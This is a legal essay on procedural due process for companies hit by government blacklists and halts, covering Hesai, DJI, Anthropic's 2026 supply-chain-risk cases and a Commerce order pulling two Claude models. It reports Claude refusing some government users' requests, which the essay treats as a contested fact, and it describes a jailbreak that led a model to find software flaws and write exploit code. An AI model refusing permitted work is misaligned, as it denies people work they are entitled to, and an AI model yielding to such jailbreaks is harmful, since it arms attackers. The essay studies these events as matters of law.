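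In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered the Ralls Corporation to give up four companies it had bought that were developing wind farms in Oregon. The order followed a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases for security risks. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given Ralls notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Ralls had already bought the companies, so it had a property interest in them and did not need to show damage to its reputation.

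### Hesai's place on the list

Hesai makes light-based distance sensors (lidar), mainly for driver-assistance systems and self-driving vehicles. Each year the Secretary of Defense must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The statute does not require him to warn a company before he lists it.

The Secretary first listed Hesai on January 31, 2024, and Hesai sued in May. On October 15, he withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company, citing additional grounds and evidence. He did not show Hesai the unclassified material or let it respond before the new decision was final. A trial court ruled for the government, reasoning that any due process violation was harmless because Hesai had not shown that the lack of a hearing hurt it.

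The D.C. Circuit reversed on August 18, 2026. Judge Garcia found a protected liberty interest under the stigma-plus doctrine because the label hurt Hesai's reputation and federal law barred listed companies from Defense Department contracts and from certain contracts, grants and loans offered by two other departments. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted and could not get. Garcia answered that a company loses something as soon as it can no longer compete "in common with all other persons". He pointed out that the Supreme Court in *Constantineau* had not asked whether the woman on the police notice planned to buy alcohol in town.

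The statutory bars also distinguish Hesai from General Electric, whose losses in its 2010 case came only from the market's reaction.

The government's first reason for not waiting was that the list protects national security. Garcia replied that the court had rejected this argument in 2001. A security concern can change the form of the hearing, for example by keeping classified evidence out, but does not by itself justify delaying the hearing.

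The government's second reason was that, with advance notice, a company might hide its ties to China by "spinning off assets to create new entities" or concealing who owned it. Garcia found no explanation of how Hesai, whose shares trade publicly, would do this. Hesai had also been on the list for more than eight months, so it already had an incentive to hide its ties. The government cited *Calero-Toledo*, but Garcia replied that advance warning could have let the owner in that case remove the yacht, while nothing suggested that warning Hesai would prevent the Secretary from listing it.

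Garcia rejected the argument about evasion for lack of evidence about Hesai, so the government could try it again with better evidence about another company. The argument could be stronger against a private company with obscure owners that is facing its first listing, because such a company might well restructure itself if it had a month's notice.

He also refused to treat the error as harmless. Hesai could not easily say what it would have submitted, because it had not seen the evidence it needed to answer. The court could not assume either way whether a response would have changed the Secretary's mind.

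Hesai gained little from winning, at least at first. Because of the security concerns, the court left the 2024 listing in place while the Secretary gave the company the process it was owed. The Secretary had also listed Hesai again in June 2026. In the case of Robert Richardson's house in Atlanta, a court likewise found a due process violation but let the result stand.

### Why DJI lost four days earlier

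DJI, the Chinese drone maker, had been on the same list since October 2022, and the Secretary had never given it advance notice either. But the court rejected its due process claim in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (August 14, 2026), in an opinion by Judge Garcia.

The difference was in what DJI's lawyers argued. A company can prove the "plus" in stigma-plus by showing either that the government has formally excluded it from some category of work or that the stigma is severe enough to broadly prevent it from pursuing its business. Hesai argued the first. DJI mentioned that it could not sell to the Defense Department but argued only the second, so the court held that it had forfeited the first.

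The second is much harder to prove. DJI said that one of its largest US contractors and another major client had stopped buying its drones, and that several states had barred their agencies from using them. But the company sold to consumers and businesses around the world and by its own account still led the market. Garcia cited testimony to a congressional commission that it had 90 percent of global consumer sales. By contrast, the court had ruled in 1980 for a dairy company that did almost all its business with the government. Because DJI had not shown a protected interest, the court did not need to decide whether the company should have received notice. A large AI developer with many private customers would face the same difficulty if it relied on damage to its reputation alone.

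DJI's case also shows that a company can receive all the unclassified evidence it is entitled to see and still not know what it most needs to answer. The Secretary gave DJI a report on its 2025 listing, but he had blacked out his entire explanation of how the company contributed to China's defense industry. The law lets him show classified information to a judge *ex parte*. DJI won its challenge to the finding that it contributed to that industry, but not under the Due Process Clause. The appeals court held that the trial judge had been wrong to find enough support for the finding in the unclassified record, and sent the case back.

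### Three actions against Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

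The case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) concerned what the government did next:

1. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for some agencies to phase it out.
2. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with the company, "effective immediately".
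3. On March 4, Anthropic received a letter, dated the day before, that formally designated it under section 3252 of the defense procurement laws. The designation excluded it from supplying the department's national security systems, even as a subcontractor.

Judge Rita Lin suspended all three actions on March 26. On August 27, she granted summary judgment to Anthropic, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial. She ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, and misused section 3252.

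Lin followed *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier, on the protected interest. Section 3252 addresses the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, so the designation officially labeled Anthropic, an American company, an adversary. The three actions also took away its right to be considered for federal work and to do business with defense contractors. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the orders.

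The government also argued that not every agency had complied before then. Lin looked instead at what the agencies were told to do, much as the Eleventh Circuit had looked at what the warrant for Richardson's house allowed. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### The four-page memorandum

Lin found the government's whole rationale in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Michael dated it March 2, one business day after the two posts. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, so the only assessment of the company came from the person on the other side of the dispute. Courts have been wary of relying on one side's assessment since *Fuentes*, although Michael had no obvious financial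 stake, unlike a furniture seller seeking repossession.

His main concern was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the military crossed one of the company's red lines. Anthropic learned of this reasoning only after it sued. It then filed sworn statements from two executives that explained how the system works:

- Once Anthropic delivers a model to the department, the model does not change, and the company cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down.
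- Anthropic cannot see what military users type.
- Nobody can update Claude piecemeal like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one.
- The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before the department approves it for use.

The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still warned that the company might shut off Claude during an operation. He dropped the claim a week later, and the government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

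Lin concluded that the department had acted on "a core misunderstanding" that Anthropic could easily have cleared up. This case shows the value of a prior hearing more clearly than any other in this line. Loudermill could only have explained what he believed when he filled in a form, whereas Anthropic could have corrected the central factual claim with a letter. The department already had a team that tested Claude and could check the answer.

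Lin's other findings make it less certain that a letter would have worked. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had prepared the memorandum to justify a decision they had already made, so they might have read the company's letter and gone ahead anyway. When the government made a similar argument, that its breaches of section 3252 were harmless, Lin wrote that Hegseth's commitment to his decision did not rule out that better information would have changed his mind. Even if it had not, he would have had to act with the company's answer in front of him, and a court could have asked why he disregarded it.

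### Why future models were not an emergency

The government's fallback argument was that, because AI models are opaque, Anthropic could hide a flaw in a future version of Claude that the department might not find. Lin answered that the department tested each model on its intended tasks, and that nothing in the record suggested this testing would miss such a flaw. More importantly, the department decided when to start using a new model, so concerns about future models were "not exigent" and did not excuse the department from hearing Anthropic first.

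The finding is persuasive when the government is a customer, because it can refuse the next delivery while it holds a hearing. It is less helpful when the government fears what a developer might release to the public, because officials may be unable to refuse the release. Lin held only that the department could protect itself from this risk by waiting, not that future AI risks can never be urgent.

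### Later review, deference and secrecy

The government argued that Anthropic had enough chances to respond afterwards. It could ask the department to reconsider the formal designation within 30 days, challenge it in court, or sue for breach of contract. Lin replied that officials needed a strong reason to rely on a later hearing, such as the danger in *Al Haramain* that assets would be moved out of reach, and that they had not given one. Hegseth's post ended with "This decision is final," and neither his post nor the president's offered a way to appeal within the government.

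In his ultimatum, Hegseth had at least warned Anthropic what would happen if it refused his terms, and the two sides had exchanged emails about those terms for months. But Anthropic could respond only to what it knew about, and a company can't learn from a demand to accept a contract term by Friday that officials suspect it of being willing to sabotage military software. Even the minimum process required by *Loudermill* includes an explanation of the employer's evidence.

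Lin accepted that a real and urgent security interest would weigh heavily under the *Mathews* factors, but not that officials could establish one just by mentioning national security. The officials' conduct also made an emergency hard to believe. Three days before he called Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had considered forcing it to supply Claude. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model.

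Section 3252 lets the department limit what it discloses about a designation, and the government argued that following the statute was enough to satisfy due process. Lin rejected this on the same ground as the Supreme Court in *Loudermill*, that a legislature cannot set the constitutional minimum. The secrecy argument was also weak on the facts, since the government had filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

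The statute also required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Lin found only boilerplate statements that none were available. The department could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and had filed his own brief supporting the government in the related appeal. The uncertainty he describes is a good reason for the department to choose another vendor, which Lin left it free to do. It does not explain why a contractor had to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military, or why officials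 could not hear Anthropic before ordering it.

### How far the August ruling goes

Lin based her due process ruling only on Anthropic's liberty interest and did not decide whether the company also had a property interest, as it claimed. *Ralls* and *Di-Chem* are more helpful to a developer that wants to protect a model, a data center or a customer contract as property.

She also wrote that in many cases the department could lawfully use section 3252 without a prior hearing, because it would have shown exigent circumstances or because the target would be a foreign actor without due process rights. A hostile company that did little federal business might have no claim either. Anthropic won as a domestic company with substantial federal work, and the government had shown no urgency.

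The case was about a blacklist. Nobody ordered Anthropic to stop training Claude or withdraw it from the public, so Lin had no reason to consider what such an order would take away. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export directive to the company raises that question more directly.

Anthropic also got a stronger remedy than Hesai. Lin decided to set aside the designation and issue a permanent injunction, and refused to delay the injunction for even a week. But she did so partly because the government had also violated the First Amendment and section 3252. A company that proves only a lack of notice may get only what Hesai received.

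### The opposite result in Washington

The department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must challenge exclusions under that law in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It lost the second, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, accepted a later hearing as enough and rejected the due process claim, because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to object.

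The 2018 law differs from section 3252 in ways that helped the government. It covers the risk that "any person," not just an adversary, might tamper with a system. It also normally requires the department to give notice and a chance to respond before acting, but its head can temporarily delay both if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. He must then provide them as soon as practicable. This is close to the constitutional rule in *Hesai*, provided that courts check whether the urgency is real.

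The two courts also emphasized different facts. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model after delivering it. Katsas focused on the restrictions the company trains into Claude beforehand, which had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". He also mentioned a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation, which left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

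Lin had looked at similar incidents and given them little weight. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked how the military used Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei had told the department before February 27 that the company did not object. Much of the disagreement came from which facts each judge emphasized, as it did between Kennedy and O'Connor in *Good*.

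Katsas's ruling is hard to reconcile with *Hesai* unless the military operation supplied the specific urgency that was missing there. The same three judges had given that reading some support in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. They called the meaning of an "urgent" security interest a novel and difficult question in their order, which is reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they compared the financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The news site MeriTalk reported that they also thought Anthropic's interests seemed "primarily financial in nature". This recalls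 Brennan's remark in *Goldberg* that a blacklisted contractor does not face the desperation of someone on welfare.

The department's own timetable is the best argument that the matter wasn't urgent. Hegseth's post required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. If the military could rely on the model for that long, it could probably have taken a week to read the company's reply. A brief pause in signing new contracts would have addressed any concern the government might raise that those contracts would make Claude harder to remove.

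On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the 2018 law even though Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

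The government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business. If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case, it could decide how specific the reasons must be when the government acts without a hearing during a military operation.

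## Which features does an AI halt share with these deprivations?

The blacklisting cases were about who could do business with Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went further and ordered an AI halt. Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

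### The June order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work. On June 9, the company released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block hacking. A "jailbreak" is a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards.

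Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported most of what happened next:

1. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic.
2. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else, and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.
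3. At 1 p.m. on June 12, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details.
4. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
5. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick required a license for access from "any destination worldwide" and by any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, explained how to apply for a license, and set no end date.

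The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but none this broad. Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

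Lawyers doubted that these provisions applied. A user of Fable 5 sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the stored numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but thought it far from clear that remote use counted as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called that reading "a considerable stretch". A court that agreed could strike down the order without deciding whether Anthropic should have had a hearing.

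### What the government said

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defense of the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that officials had asked the company to fix it or pull the model. According to his account in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Amodei dismissed the danger and declined to repair the safeguards.

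Lutnick gave a different formal reason, the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. He declined to confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other departments had formally reviewed the order. Kessler said the law did not require such a review. Anthropic's account confirms that officials knew of the Amazon report before they acted. The report very likely helped prompt the order,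 but officials have not published their evaluation, so nobody outside the government can tell how much else they relied on.

### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained another safeguard that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and had promised to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

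Anthropic chose to work with officials rather than sue, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) observed. But one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. It reportedly claims mainly that the department exceeded its powers under export and emergency economic law.

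The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for the court to set aside. No court appears to have ruled on whether the June order violated due process, so the Supreme Court's older cases are the best guide to how a judge might decide.

### Did the phone calls amount to a hearing?

*Loudermill* requires notice, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. The notice can be oral, so a phone call is not automatically too informal. Anthropic had more than four hours between the 1 p.m. call and the letter. That day, its executives told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. If Sacks is right about what officials told Amodei, the government can argue that Anthropic had a short prior hearing and lost.

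Anthropic said it received only "verbal" evidence. It reviewed a report that it *believed* was the basis of the order, so it had to guess what it was answering. Brennan objected to that kind of guessing in *Goldberg*. The calls also seem to have been about the jailbreak, while the letter relied on foreign military intelligence. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping users in adversary countries off its models, and Anthropic could have described how it did so.

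On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic. In their letter, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the company had received "the factual basis underlying the Department's concern" and a chance to remedy any problem. A judge would need answers to the same questions. On the facts now public, the calls look more like an ultimatum than a hearing, but a transcript could change that.

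### Whose property did the order take?

A developer that wants a prior hearing must show a protected interest. Anthropic owned its models and had contracts to supply them, and until June 12 it needed no license to do so. The order therefore took away something Anthropic already had, as the president's order did in *Ralls*. The order also resembles the one in *Doehr*, where the owner kept his house but lost some of his freedom to deal with it.

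The government would reply that nobody has a right to export. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court said that no individual has a vested right to foreign trade broad enough to limit Congress's power over it. The argument is strongest when applied to customers abroad, weaker for a foreign engineer in California, and weakest for the American customers who lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

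A claim based on reputation would be harder. Hesai's name was on a public list, but Lutnick wrote to Anthropic privately. In *Loudermill*, the liberty claim failed because the employee had not alleged that the board published its reasons. Sacks and other officials criticized Anthropic in public after the order, but under *Paul v. Davis* criticism alone is not enough to support such a claim.

Customers face a separate problem, because a halt directed at an AI company may harm them only indirectly. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying a nursing home that it considered substandard, and the residents wanted a hearing before they had to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that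 Legion claimed a "contractual right" to use Fable 5 and said Anthropic had cut it off only because the government ordered it to. Legion's claim is stronger than the residents' in one respect, because Lutnick's order expressly barred foreign nationals such as Legion's developers. An American customer with no foreign staff would have more trouble distinguishing its case from *O'Bannon*.

### A business loss that nobody may repay

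A company's size may reduce how much process it gets, but does not remove its claim. Anthropic was in far less need than the families in *Goldberg*. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and its other models kept running, so it would lose if need were the test. But in *Di-Chem* the Court protected the bank account of North Georgia Finishing, which was not destitute either.

Some customers had more to lose. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said a company could not regain the competitive ground it lost during a suspension. Plaintiffs have an incentive to describe their losses this way, and the halt lasted only 18 days. Still, a small company that has built its product on one model resembles a dismissed employee more than a developer with several models to sell does.

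The halt was also temporary and, on paper, partial. Stewart wrote in *Fuentes* that even a temporary loss required a hearing, and White wrote in *Doehr* that a partial one did too. The suspension cases favor the government, because the Court let New York suspend Barchi for 15 days before a hearing, provided that one followed promptly. Lutnick set no end date, so on June 12 nobody knew whether the halt would last for days or years.

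Notice could have reduced the harm even if Anthropic had no answer to the accusation, because a few days' warning might have let it keep the models available to at least some Americans. The government could say that it barred only foreign nationals, and that Anthropic caused the wider loss by not knowing who its users were. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly. It later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data.

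Money is less likely to repair the loss from an AI halt than the losses in most of the earlier cases. A welfare recipient who won a later hearing received back payments, and the sellers in *Fuentes* had to post a bond for double the value of the goods. The federal government posts no bond when it orders a halt, and it is usually immune from suits over profits lost to a regulatory decision. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but winning may restore only its freedom to operate. A hearing before the halt is therefore more valuable, as it was for the homeowners in *Doehr* whose lost sales no bond could restore.

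### Could Anthropic have corrected the facts?

Officials and Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but they disagreed about how dangerous it was. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreign users denied them little they could not get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response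 seemed "way out of line" with it.

A written reply can establish facts like these. Test results, like the medical reports in *Mathews*, do not depend on how a witness speaks. They are also easier to check than Doehr's account of a fight, because a government laboratory can run the same prompts. Commerce had such a laboratory, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding would have been useful on June 12, although safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious gap.

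The tests cover only what one technique produced, and officials may have worried about what a better technique would soon produce. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. A hearing on that point would have relied more on judgment and less on measurement, so Anthropic would have had a weaker case that officials had simply made a mistake.

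The outcome supports both sides. Anthropic and the government agreed on a technical fix within 18 days, so perhaps they could have done so before the halt. But on Sacks's account, the company had refused to fix the problem until the government forced it to. In *Montrym*, Burger accepted that a state could suspend licenses before a hearing, partly because this pressured drivers to cooperate. Kessler made a similar point when he told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Stewart's objection in *Montrym* also applies to AI companies. If skipping a hearing is useful because it frightens people into cooperating, the government can always give that as a reason to skip one.

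### Amazon's mixed motives

In *Fuentes* and *Doehr*, the Court distrusted accusers who stood to gain. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so the halt threatened its own investment, but it also sells cloud computing to the government and develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Amazon may be more credible than the seller in *Fuentes* who wanted a stove back, because it reported a problem with its own investment.

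The government also chose what to do with the report, which weakens the comparison with *Fuentes*. A Florida clerk signed whatever the seller filled in, while Commerce says it made its own assessment. If CAISI reproduced the jailbreak and found it dangerous before the order, the government had something like the drug test in *Barchi*. If officials relied mainly on Amazon's description, they were closer to the judge who read DiGiovanni's five sentences.

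The decision makers had a history with Anthropic too, since they belonged to the administration that had blacklisted the company in February for reasons a judge later found retaliatory. Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. This history is a reason for someone outside the dispute to check the facts, though it doesn't show that Lutnick acted in bad faith, and the Commerce Department gained no money from the halt.

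### Were there milder measures?

Under *Good*, the government had to show that a restraining order or another milder step would not have protected its interests. In June, officials could say they had tried a milder step by asking Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model voluntarily. If the company did refuse, its refusal is the strongest part of the government's case.

The government later used other measures that it could have considered on the first day. It exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees on June 26. It also accepted an additional safeguard for Fable 5 that sends blocked requests to a weaker model. Officials could have ordered Anthropic to block all software security work for a week, leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. That would have been crude, since the safeguards already blocked many harmless requests, but it would have addressed the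 reported problem directly.

The jailbreak is a weaker reason for including Mythos 5 in the order, because only vetted partners could use it and it had fewer safeguards to bypass. Officials also worried about who those partners were. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list the government had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had promptly cut off one such company when asked. The government could have made the same request about others. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, which suggests that part of the concern predated June 12.

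### Is a model more like the house or the yacht?

A data center resembles the house in *Good*. It occupies land, draws large amounts of electricity and cannot leave the country, so it will still be there if an official gives its owner three days' notice of a hearing.

The weights are more like the yacht, because they are computer files that someone with access can copy to another country. Unlike with a yacht, the government can seize the original and still not control the copies. If a developer plans to publish its weights for anyone to download, a hearing after publication is nearly useless to the government, since no order to the developer can recall the files from everyone who has them.

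Fable 5 was not in that position because, as Rozenshtein notes, the weights of a model that people use remotely never leave the developer's servers. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had little reason to hide its main product abroad. Under the approach in *Hesai*, officials would have to show why this particular developer might move these particular weights. If they showed that, they could order the developer not to copy or publish the weights before the hearing, much as Kennedy suggested a restraining order for a house.

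The comparison covers only the danger that property will disappear, but a model can also do harm while it stays where it is. Modern AI models can work as agents, which act on other computers without waiting for a person to approve each step. An agent that gets into a hospital's network may do its damage in minutes, long before officials could arrange even a telephone hearing. The mine in *Hodel* is a better comparison for that danger, because it also could not move but could injure people if it kept operating.

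### The possibility of mass harm

None of the seven cases in which the Court required a prior hearing involved a serious risk to the public. If New York paid an ineligible family for another month, it lost a month's money. If the government waited to take Good's house, he kept collecting rent. If officials wrongly leave a dangerous AI model running, it could harm very many people, and they may have no connection with the developer. Anthropic warned investors in its share offering that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

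The strongest reason not to apply *Goldberg* or *Di-Chem* mechanically to AI is that a large enough harm can justify acting on a small probability. Suppose a three-day delay carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a cyberattack that would cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected cost of waiting is $100 million, which could easily be more than the developer would lose in those three days.

But the answer depends on the one-in-10,000 figure. If the real figure is one in 10 million, the expected cost falls to $100,000 and the hearing is cheap by comparison. Officials who can choose the probability without evidence can justify skipping any hearing by describing a bad enough disaster. The size of the possible harm is a good reason to require less proof, as the Court seems to have done for the poultry in *Cold Storage*, but not to require none. It does not supply the "substantial assurance" the Court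 asked for in *Mallen*. A general warning to investors is not evidence of whether a particular model was dangerous at a particular time.

A mistaken halt can also endanger the public, so the public has an interest on both sides, as it did with welfare in *Goldberg*. Security teams use the same abilities as attackers, but to find flaws before someone exploits them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the June controls. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for danger, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them.

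Another difference is that the developer usually knows far more about its product than officials do. It can reproduce a problem, search its records for signs of misuse and say how long a repair would take. Officials could therefore learn more from a hearing, but they would find the developer's answers hard to check, and the developer has a great deal of money at stake. An outside tester could help with both problems, but only if the tester already has access to the model when the dispute begins.

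### A training run stopped over a month-old evaluation

Suppose government testers examine an early version of a model on May 1 and conclude that it could help someone design a biological weapon. On June 1, without warning, officials order the developer to stop training it. The public cannot use the model yet.

*Good* is the closest match to this case. The data center will still be there next week, and the officials' delay suggests that they could have heard from the developer during the past month. *Hesai* supports the same conclusion, since the company had already been on the list for more than eight months. An independent evaluation may prove that the risk is real, but like Good's conviction, it does not show why the government cannot wait for a hearing.

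The developer could also offer relevant evidence at a hearing. A model changes as training continues, so a month-old test result may be out of date. The developer might have newer tests, or might have removed the dangerous material from the training data. Officials might argue that another month of training has made the model more dangerous, and that possibility is also a reason to look at recent evidence. If officials fear theft or early release, they can order tighter security and forbid release until the hearing is over.

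The developer's protected interest would be its property in the computers and the unfinished model, and *Doehr* supports the view that losing the use of them is enough. The claim would be weaker if a statute already required a permit for large training runs and left the decision to an official's discretion, because under *Roth* the developer would then have only a hope of getting a permit. The loss may be modest. Developers regularly save their progress during training, so a short pause delays the work and leaves equipment idle but does not destroy the model. The required hearing might therefore be only a written exchange over a few days.

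A halt could become urgent again if the next stage of training were itself dangerous, for example because the developer was about to give the model access to outside systems. Officials could then block that step immediately and hold the hearing before stopping the rest of the training.

### A deployed model withdrawn over a disputed jailbreak

In the second case, a company reports it can bypass the safeguards on a widely used model. The developer says the bypass reveals nothing people could not get from other models. Officials want to withdraw the model from everyone.

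If the officials have only the report, *Doehr* is the closest precedent, because the decision would rest on one side's account of a disputed fact. The ruling for Anthropic in *Anthropic v. Department of War* also helps the developer, since it shows how government officials can continue to misunderstand a technical point when nobody asks the company. The developer should at least see the report and have time to run the same prompts, which might take a day, or a few hours if the technique is simple.

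If a government laboratory has reproduced the bypass and found that it gives attackers an ability that weaker models do not, the case looks more like *Barchi*. Officials would have probable cause, a specific danger and evidence that does not depend on the accuser. They could withdraw the model before a hearing, as long as the developer got one within days. *Montrym* would also help them, because Burger gave states wide freedom over public safety even where the facts were partly in dispute.

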